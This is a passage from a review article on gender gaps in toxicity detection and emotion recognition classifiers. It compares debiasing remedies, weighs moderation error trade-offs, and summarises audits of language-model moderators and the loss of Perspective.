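| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap by almost a third. To see how, suppose a biography has 100 words, five of them gendered. Each gendered word adds 1 to a total if female and −1 if male. The other 95 words have slight gender associations that together add anything from −10 to 10. The total is then between −5 and 15 for a woman and between −15 and 5 for a man. Because these ranges overlap, the total is a poor guide to gender. After standard debiasing, the 95 ordinary words add nothing, so the total is always 5 for a woman and −5 for a man, which is enough to tell them apart every time.

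About 95% of the words in the real biographies were ordinary, and they had obscured the gendered ones. Removing the gender component from the ordinary words made the person's gender easier for the classifier to detect, and the classifier used it to guess the occupation. Strong debiasing removes this component from every word and gives "he" and "she" the same vector, which also removes the signal from the gendered words.

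How far this carries over to toxicity and emotion depends on how useful gender is for predicting the label. Gender is very useful for predicting occupations. For example, women outnumber men ten to one among the nurses in this dataset (the published table has its two column headings swapped). When the toxic shares for the two genders are 10% and 12%, a classifier gains little from clearer information about gender. It could gain a lot on tweets collected by searching for sexist terms, but when Park and colleagues tried debiased embeddings on such tweets, the gaps barely changed. In a transformer, the representation of "nurse" can also pick up gender from a nearby "she", regardless of its initial embedding.

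### Hiding gender inside the model

Adversarial training is meant to remove gender from the classifier's internal representation of a text. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from that representation, and training penalises the classifier whenever the prediction is right. The developer needs gender labels for the training texts but not for new ones.

In *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task*, Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou (2022) looked for a remedy that needs neither balanced data nor gender-swapped copies. They were concerned that removing gender information could make a classifier worse at its task. Adversarial training worked best of the methods they tried, which included weighting the training examples. It reduced the true positive rate gap by two to three points and lowered performance by less than one point. A reduction of that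 size would nearly close a three-point gap but leave most of a ten-point gap.

Odbal and colleagues also found that models trained on women's data often did better than models trained on men's, though the two showed opposite trends for some emotions. This fits Thelwall's finding that men's reviews are harder to classify even when the classifier is trained only on men's reviews.

On the biographies, Han and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the gap from 16.0 to 12.7 points, with 81.1% accuracy, and took about 30% longer than ordinary training. Balancing within occupations reduced the gap more and took less time than ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy more. Using several adversaries did no better on the biographies, and on the dialect tweets it took 109 times as long as ordinary training (about an hour instead of 35 seconds).

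A more drastic method, iterative nullspace projection, finds the direction in the representation that best predicts gender, removes it, and repeats this many times. It produced the smallest gap on biographies, 6.7 points, but accuracy fell to 70.5%. On the dialect tweets, it made the gap slightly larger. Han and colleagues note that both methods can do better with more tuning.

It is also hard to hide gender completely. After strong debiasing, Prost and colleagues could still guess it correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common gender. According to *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (2024), a small neural network can easily recover gender after most debiasing methods, and the paper's own method doesn't reliably erase it either.

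A milder alternative is to penalise the classifier for relying on gendered words while leaving the rest of the representation alone. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = errors on the task + α × reliance on gendered words

The number α sets the strength of the penalty and was chosen using separate data to give a good balance of accuracy and fairness. Most versions of the penalty reduced the false negative gap with little or no loss of accuracy.

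None of these methods helps if a man's post contains too little evidence of his feelings. Hiding the writer's gender from a classifier could even reduce its accuracy if men and women mean different things by the same words. For example, if women who write "I'm fine" are usually content and men who write it are usually unhappy, the classifier would need to know the writer's gender to label both correctly.

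### Correcting the labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared automatic debiasing with changing the labels. They used 86,000 tweets and RoBERTa to study two known problems, false positives on harmless mentions of minority identities and on African American English. "Female" is on their list of identity words, but they give no separate results for gender.

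One method trained two models together. A simple model used only the suspicious features, such as swear words, and the main model learned from whatever the simple one couldn't predict. The researchers then discarded the simple model. The other method kept only a third of the training tweets, chosen by how hard they were for RoBERTa to learn.

| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate, identity mentions | False positive rate, African American English |
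|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 94.2% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| Two models, trigger words | 90.4% | 11.2% | |
| Two models, dialect | | | 16.1% |
| Random third of the tweets | 94.1% | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 94.5% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Relabelled tweets | | | 12.7% |

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labeled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewrite harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 tweets, or 12% of those labeled toxic in African American English. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

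Relabelling reduced dialect bias more than any automatic method did, though training on only the hardest third of examples came within a point of it. The two methods differed more clearly on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling reduced this gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest third reduced it only to 5.3. The comparison assumes that both groups are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

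These results favour the view that labels are the problem, but only for dialect. The annotators had apparently misjudged a dialect that many of them didn't speak, and it isn't clear that women and men misjudge each other's language as badly. The closest evidence on gender is discouraging, because LEIA was trained on writers' own mood tags and still made more errors on men's posts.

### Separate thresholds for women and men

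The remaining remedies leave the trained classifier unchanged and change how its output is used. The oldest uses a different threshold for each group.

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 catches 80% of the sad posts by women and 70% of those by men. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 for men might raise their figure to 80%, but it would also produce more false positives, perhaps raising the rate for men from 5% to 9% while the rate for women stays at 5%. If men's posts contain less evidence of sadness, no pair of thresholds can equalise both missed posts and false positives without making the results for women worse.

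They also require the program to know each author's gender whenever it runs. TalkLife could meet this requirement, but most websites could not. For mention gaps, the text usually gives the gender. But two comments that differ only in using "he" or "she" could then get the same score but different labels, which causal fairness forbids.

Separate classification thresholds for each gender appear not to have been tested as a remedy for gender gaps in toxicity detection or emotion recognition. Chen and colleagues excluded all methods that correct a classifier's output, citing a 2022 study in which resampling and reweighting gave better statistical fairness.

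The closest evidence comes from a classifier that Han and colleagues built with one shared component and a separate component for each group. It needs a group label for every new text. On biographies, it increased the gap from 16.0 to 19.2 points, because having the gender label made it easier to apply the skew in the training data. With balanced training data the gap was 9.2 points, barely better than the 9.7 from balancing alone. On the dialect tweets, the same combination reduced the gap from 21.5 to 13.8. Giving a classifier the author's group may therefore help when groups write differently, but only after the developer has removed the skew.

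### Averaging over swapped versions

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, correct the score after classification and need no retraining. They score the original text, a version with the gendered words swapped and a gender-neutral version, and average the three:

corrected score = (original + swapped + neutral) / 3

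For example, a word-list tool called SentimentR scored "My sister is in an earthquake" at −0.20, the "brother" version at −0.04 and the "sibling" version at −0.20. The corrected score is −0.15 for all three. As long as each swap is reversible, changing the gendered words can't change the corrected score. The correction doesn't address other differences between texts about women and men, and it can't reduce the author gap.

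The researchers applied the method to posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco. Only 137 of 10,053 posts contained gendered words, and all five sentiment tools showed little gender bias on them. The posts weren't labeled with their correct sentiment, so the study doesn't show whether averaging makes the scores more accurate.

Their measure of bias can also be high when a tool scores women and men the same, because it adds the distance between the original and neutral scores to the distance between the swapped and neutral scores. SentimentR gave "My girlfriend is in an earthquake" and the "boyfriend" version the same score, −0.20, but it gave the "partner" version 0.12, presumably because "partner" is a positive word in its word list. The measured bias was 0.65, one of the largest in the table. VADER scored every post as neutral and so had almost no measured bias, though Yeganegi and colleagues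 acknowledge that a tool like that would be useless.

This method scores each text three times instead of once and uses a language model to find the gendered words and suggest replacements. The added computation is small for a word list but could be significant for a large model that screens millions of comments.

### Checks when a language model answers

Users of a prompted language model usually can't retrain it, so recent work tries to correct it as it answers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a method called FairToT for texts that express hatred indirectly. It works as follows:

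1. Replace the group named in a sentence with a blank, then with each of several groups, and ask the model how likely each version is to be hateful.
2. Calculate how much the answers vary between groups, for this sentence and over the whole dataset, and combine the two into a risk score.
3. If the risk is at least 0.35, ask the model to reconsider all the versions together and give them nearly equal probabilities.

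The measured variation between groups fell from about 0.1 to 0.00007 in many of the tests, but the prompt in the third step instructs the model to keep the probabilities within 0.02 of each other, and then to adjust them in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. For four groups, that pattern has a variance of 0.000069, exactly the figure in the paper's worked example. The experiment shows that the model followed the instruction, but it can't show whether the judgements improved, because Ren and colleagues deliberately did not measure accuracy.

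The check also seems less selective than its title suggests. In the worked example, the dataset's overall variation alone adds 0.43 to every sentence's risk score, so all of them exceed the threshold of 0.35. A version for women and men would need three questions per text and usually a fourth. The worked example defines its groups by race and religion, and its two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, are several generations old.

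A simpler remedy is to ask for fairness in the original prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Civil Comments. For gender, the instruction reduced the average change after a swap from 2.4 to 1.8 points and the false positive gap from 1.4 to 0.4, but the false negative gap rose from 3.7 to 5.2. Giving the model examples instead raised all three measures. Paired examples also seemed to backfire when Herbert and colleagues used them for emotion labels, whereas fine-tuning on swapped captions made the labels for women and men more alike.

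### Which remedies have been tested on which gap

The table counts only tests on gender in toxicity detection or emotion recognition, so it leaves out the results for biographies and dialects. "Success" means the gap shrank, even if it did not close.

| Remedy | Author gap | Mention gap | Annotator gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per gender | Tested without success | Tested with success for false negatives, without for false positives | Untested |
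| Equal label rates, by resampling or reweighting | Tested without success | Tested with success on real texts, without on swapped ones | Untested |
| Swapped copies | Untested (an author can't be swapped) | Tested with success on swapped texts, with mixed results on real ones | Untested |
| Debiased word embeddings | Untested | Tested without success | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Tested with success | Untested | Untested |
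| Penalty for relying on gendered words | Untested | Tested with success | Untested |
| Different annotators or self-labels | Tested without success | Untested | Tested without success |
| Separate outputs for women's and men's judgements | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate thresholds | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Averaging over swapped versions | Untested | Tested with success on swapped texts | Untested |
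| Fairness instruction in the prompt | Untested | Tested with success on swapped texts, without for false negatives | Untested |

Several cells in the author column each depend on a single study. The evidence that equal numbers and equal label rates fail comes from Thelwall's hotel and restaurant reviews, which he balanced by rating. The evidence that adversarial training works comes from Odbal and colleagues, whose texts were apparently written by women and men rather than about them. Separate outputs for women's and men's judgements count as untested because researchers have measured how well such models predict labels, but not whether the gap between women and men shrinks.

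### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

Most of these studies change one thing and leave the other possible causes in place. A better experiment would repeat Thelwall's same-gender training with a transformer and with posts about feelings, and vary the labels and the starting model as well. Researchers would take posts whose authors had stated their gender and tagged their own mood, match them by mood, topic, length and the author's age, and train a classifier on every combination of:

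- posts by women, posts by men, or an equal mix
- the authors' own tags, labels from women annotators, or labels from men annotators
- an ordinary pretrained model, a model pretrained with swapped copies, or a model with no pretraining

They would then test all 27 classifiers on new posts by women and men, with the authors' tags as the correct answers.

If skewed data causes the author gap, training only on men's posts should remove or reverse it. If the annotators cause it, the gap should be smaller for classifiers trained on the authors' tags. If stereotypes from pretraining cause it, the gap should depend on the starting model. And if men's posts contain less evidence of feeling, the gap should appear in all 27 classifiers and in human readers.

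This is feasible. With error rates near 30%, about 4,000 test posts per gender would be enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of one percentage point, and TalkLife has far more posts than that. Each classifier would need several training runs because the gap can vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues trained ALBERT five times on the same toxicity data, the gap for toxic comments had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs, which is larger than many reported improvements.

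## Which errors matter when these systems are used

The harm a classifier's errors do depends on how its output is used, so the size of an error gap does not show how much harm they do. A website may delete a comment, a support service may contact the writer, or a researcher measuring public mood may add it to a count. Each use calls for a different kind of equality between women and men, and measuring public mood does not require equal error rates.

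### Removing comments

When a website removes comments automatically, a false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. If the comment was about women, readers also lose a harmless contribution to that discussion. A false negative leaves abuse of women online, where its target and other women can read it. Both errors therefore tend to hurt women, and with a given classifier, reducing one usually increases the other.

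Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments about women, 500 of them abusive, and can choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 275 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 125 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 150 more abusive comments and removes 285 more harmless ones, about two for each extra abusive one caught. Lowering it to 0.5 catches only 75 more and removes another 570, almost eight for each. The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed abusive comment is than a wrongful removal, which the site can't determine from the classifier's accuracy. If the site considers a missed abusive comment five times as bad, 0.7 is the best of the three, and if it considers it ten times as bad, 0.5 is best.

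The ratio also depends on what the site does with a flagged comment. If a person checks it before removal, a false positive takes only a little of that person's time, so a lower threshold makes sense. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) recommend using classifiers as a first filter and leaving borderline cases to human reviewers, but warn that an overly cautious threshold would overwhelm the reviewers. In the example, reviewers would read 755 comments at a threshold of 0.7 and 1,400 at 0.5.

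Changing the threshold for everyone doesn't make a classifier treat women and men equally. The older classifiers trained on sexist tweets wrongly flagged more harmless posts about women and missed more abuse of men. A higher threshold would reduce the wrongful flags but miss even more abuse of men. For comment removal, each error rate should be the same for women and men, because a low false positive rate protects people who post harmless comments and a low false negative rate protects the targets of abuse. Equal precision is another aim, but it generally conflicts with equal error rates when abuse is more common in texts about one gender.

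### Spotting distress

A platform might use an emotion classifier to find people who need help. A false negative means someone in distress gets no offer of help. The harm from a false positive depends on the response. An unnecessary link to a helpline is a minor annoyance, but an unexpected visit from the police could be frightening and expose something private.

Suppose women and men each write 10,000 posts, and 200 posts in each group come from people in distress. A classifier catches 70% of these posts by women and 65% of those by men, and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts in each group. It misses 60 posts by women and 70 by men, and raises 490 false alarms for each group. About 22% of its alarms for women and 21% of those for men are correct. If an alarm only triggers a helpline link, the ten extra missed posts by men matter much more than the one-point difference in precision, and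 the platform should probably lower the threshold for everyone. If an alarm leads to a police visit, the 980 false alarms are the more urgent problem.

In this case, the platform should equalise the false negative rate by catching more of the men's distressed posts. Ignoring ten of the women's posts it now catches would also close the gap, but without helping anyone. A sensible target would therefore include a minimum, such as catching 70% of the distressed posts by each gender.

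The TalkLife results suggest that men would be at a disadvantage, because classifiers made more errors on men's posts for most moods. But a post tagged "sad" does not necessarily come from someone in danger, and people in a crisis may write differently, so the gap could be larger or smaller among the people who most need help.

### Measuring public mood

In research on public mood, errors do harm by distorting totals, since a mistake about one post usually has no consequences for its writer. False negatives make a mood look rarer than it is, and false positives make it look more common. For example, a health authority might spend too little on services for men because a classifier missed much of their sadness.

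If a share p of a group's posts are negative, and the classifier has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F for that group, then

measured share = pT + (1 − p)F

The direction of the error can depend on how common the mood is. In the earlier example, half of each gender's posts were negative, T was 0.70 and F 0.10 for women, and T was 0.65 and F 0.13 for men, so women looked slightly unhappier. If only a fifth of posts are negative, the same classifier labels 22% of women's posts and 23.4% of men's as negative, so men look unhappier. The bias attribution factor would give the wrong direction in this case.

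Researchers who know the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (measured share − F) / (T − F)

For the men's 23.4%, this gives (0.234 − 0.13) / (0.65 − 0.13), or 20%, which is correct. Researchers can therefore correct the totals even when the error rates differ by gender, as long as they know the rates for each. As with Thelwall's correction, they need suitable self-labelled posts to estimate these rates. Without this correction, the totals would be wrong even if the error rates were equal. If T were 0.70 and F 0.10 for both genders, a real difference of ten percentage points would look like six.

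The same problem affects estimates of how common abuse is. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective gives German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, so a comparison between countries could make German speakers look ruder than they are. Wang and Song warn that using the models they tested could lead researchers to under-report misogyny relative to other kinds of hate speech. Hy4 Preview missed about 9% of the hateful test sentences about women and 1% of the same sentences about other groups. If it missed the same shares of real posts, misogyny would look about 8% rarer than equally common hate speech about those other groups.

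### Recent audits of language models as moderators

Many websites are replacing older toxicity classifiers with language models. None of the recent audits described here compares texts about women with texts about men, so they can't show which gender the models treat worse. They do show that errors on texts about women differ greatly from one model to another.

In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society groups to collect 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Community members sent in some of the posts, and the team found others by searching X for keywords. Women from the three regions labelled the posts for online gender-based violence, which includes insults, threats and the publication of private details. They also marked whether each post was about women or gender minorities, so among posts without such violence, the audit can compare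 those about these groups with those that are not.

The table gives error rates for the 2,117 posts where annotators agreed sufficiently on the labels. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open moderation model from OpenAI. The last two classifiers are smaller models that the team fine-tuned on its own posts and earlier datasets.

| Classifier | Language | Gender-based violence missed | Other posts about women or gender minorities wrongly flagged | All remaining posts wrongly flagged |
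|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | Arabic | 38% | 12% | 2% |
| | French | 32% | 54% | 3% |
| | Swahili | 61% | 19% | 4% |
| Perspective | Arabic | 31% | 17% | 19% |
| | French | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned, one language | Arabic | 21% | 23% | 4% |
| | French | 21% | 45% | 6% |
| | Swahili | 22% | 66% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned, all three languages | Arabic | 16% | 59% | 10% |
| | French | 13% | 79% | 14% |
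| | Swahili | 18% | 75% | 26% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard's main problem was wrongful flagging in French and missed violence in Swahili. The classifier fine-tuned on all three languages missed much less violence but flagged most of the nonviolent posts about women or gender minorities. One of these was a remark, apparently by a woman, that a man "clearly took me as an easy girl" and had spoiled his own chances. The French slang for "easy girl" can be an insult, but here the writer used it about herself.

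This looks like the effect of a lower threshold, but a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The classifier fine-tuned only on French missed less violence than GPT-OSS-Safeguard and wrongly flagged fewer posts about women or gender minorities.

Some of the wrongful flags in the table are reasonable. Under the team's guidelines, insulting a man with a slur for women usually counts as gendered but not as gender-based violence, yet Perspective would be correct to label such a post toxic. The keyword search also probably found many harmless posts that contain abusive-sounding words, so the rates of wrongful flags may be lower on ordinary posts.

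Wang and Song asked their models for reasons as well as labels, and the reasons give some idea of why two of the models missed so much hatred of women. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentences about women that Hy4 missed, and in 9 of the 16 that DeepSeek Flash missed. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer. HateCheck's definition of hate speech did not close the gap for women, but Hy4 could follow a definition in other cases. The definition leaves out immigration status, and when given it, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught.

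GPT-5.6 Terra had the opposite problem in Arabic, where it flagged too many harmless comments. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested it on YouTube comments in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects, each labelled by three native speakers. It missed 3% to 11% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, depending on the test set, while smaller models fine-tuned on Arabic missed 12% to 26%. But across the three dialects, it wrongly flagged 18% to 23% of the comments that all three considered harmless, compared with 12% to 14% for the smaller models. Overall scores were fairly close for the two kinds of model, so a website's operators could not tell from those scores alone which error to expect.

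Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the smaller models got right. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. Whether the advice is sexist depends on whose standard is used. Each dialect had two men and one woman as annotators, so the men could outvote the woman, but all three annotators had agreed that 23 of the 35 pieces of advice were not sexist. Other women might still disagree with the three women who took part.

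A model's training may affect whether it labels too much text as abusive or too little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which models trained mainly to follow instructions labelled too little, while models also trained on human feedback labelled too much. The models in that study are old, but the result is a good reason to measure both kinds of error again whenever a website changes its model.

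Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are particularly difficult for these systems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts that contained the n-word, a slur for gay men (the f-word) or a slur for women (the b-word). At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems generally did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Every system had low agreement with the annotators, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

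The results are broken down by slur rather than by gender, so the better results for the b-word don't show that the systems treat women better than men. Women also use the n-word, and people use the b-word about men. OpenAI's moderation tool also gave many derogatory uses of the b-word very low scores for hate and harassment, which suggests it would miss a lot of abuse of women.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt did not include this assumption. The test is realistic, since websites usually lack information about a writer's group too, but it doesn't show how well the models would do with the same information as the annotators.

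Chance and Chang also expanded the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, to state that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Lowering both scores works like raising the threshold, with fewer wrongful flags but more missed abuse. Chance and Chang regard the change as a uniform shift that doesn't help the model tell the two uses apart, but the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the added statement probably helped a little.

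These systems can also miss subtle sexism. In a benchmark by Machlovi and colleagues, neither ShieldGemma nor Llama Guard flagged a remark that called seeing a woman park masterfully "a first for me". The researchers combined ten datasets in the benchmark and did not report separate results for women and men.

### What the closing of Perspective means for earlier measurements

After Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, nobody outside Google will be able to run it on new text. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

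Repeating these measurements was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the Perspective classifier without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 openings previously rated toxic were now rated non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number rated toxic by 49%. If two studies of Perspective found different gender gaps, the retraining could be the reason.

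To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

If an archived dataset records the gender of each comment's author or the people mentioned, researchers will still be able to calculate the AUC measures and error rates at any threshold. They won't be able to swap "he" and "she" in a comment and score the new version unless somebody has already done so. The archive can therefore support new tests of statistical fairness, but very few of causal fairness. Anyone who still has access to Perspective API could score gender-swapped sentences before the end of the year, but it stopped accepting requests for access in February.

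The obvious replacements have similar problems. OpenAI can change the model labelled "latest" in its moderation service at any time. Researchers can keep an unchanged copy of Detoxify, an open classifier, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Researchers who use guard models have to save the exact policy prompt as well as the model. Hartmann and colleagues want research organisations to maintain an open replacement with numbered versions, and have asked Jigsaw to release its old models and annotation guidelines.

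### Equal performance, community standards or no classifier

People who agree on the size of a gap can still disagree about what to do. One aim is equal performance for every gender. Wang and Song support a version of this aim, arguing that a valid measuring instrument must apply the same standard to every group. Outsiders can check whether a system meets it, which is an advantage. But equal error rates can mislead if the labels used to calculate them are poor, and a classifier can have equal rates because it is equally bad for everyone. Equal performance also cannot yet be shown for every gender, because hardly any dataset has enough texts by or about non-binary people.

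Others want the affected community to choose the standard. Hartmann and colleagues say a replacement for Perspective should define toxicity together with the people it affects and preserve their disagreements. *ALTO* did some of this by recruiting local women as annotators and changing the guidelines after discussing them. This seems fairer than letting a company decide alone, particularly for slang that outsiders don't understand.

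A community rarely has a single standard. The women who labelled the Arabic posts in *ALTO* often disagreed even about whether a post was gendered (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40). One of the three Moroccan annotators in the YouTube study labelled 35% of the comments sexist, while the other two labelled 53% and 54%. Somebody has to decide who belongs to the community and how to settle such disagreements. People whose comments a site might remove also have an interest in the outcome.

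The most cautious position is to use no classifier where feelings or norms are contested. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only when the meaning of a text doesn't depend on who wrote it, and sending the rest to people. This fits the argument by Binns and colleagues that no toxicity classifier is neutral. The case for this caution is stronger for emotions, because writers know things about their own feelings that are not in the text.

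Human judgement also has a gender gap. Readers of the enISEAR descriptions made more mistakes about men's feelings than about women's. People also can't read every comment on a large website, so they need software to pick out the contested ones, and current classifiers do this badly. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, the best AUC for identifying comments that divided the annotators was only 0.67. A model's reported confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes.

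The choice between these aims depends on what counts as harm, which many studies of bias don't explain. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Of these, 16% gave only a vague motive or none, and 32% gave no ethical reason for their concern. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

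Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. A researcher who claims that a classifier is biased against men should add, for example, that it misses more of men's sad posts, so a support service that relies on it will offer help to fewer of the men who need it. This detail makes the claim easier to test, because a critic can check whether any service uses the classifier this way. Blodgett and colleagues also consider demeaning or stereotyped output harmful in itself, even if nobody loses a job or a service because of it.

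One reply is that researchers can measure and correct an error gap before anyone agrees on what makes it harmful. For example, people with quite different definitions of hate speech can agree that Hy4 is wrong to accept "I have so much disdain for these women" but flag the same sentence about trans people. Waiting for a complete theory of harm could delay an obvious correction.

The reply is convincing about measurement but less so about correction. A developer could make Hy4 consistent by flagging both sentences or neither, and those choices affect different people. A remedy can also reduce one gap while widening another, as reweighting did when Chen and colleagues tried it on toxic comments. Deciding which gap matters more then requires the developer to take a view about whom each error harms.
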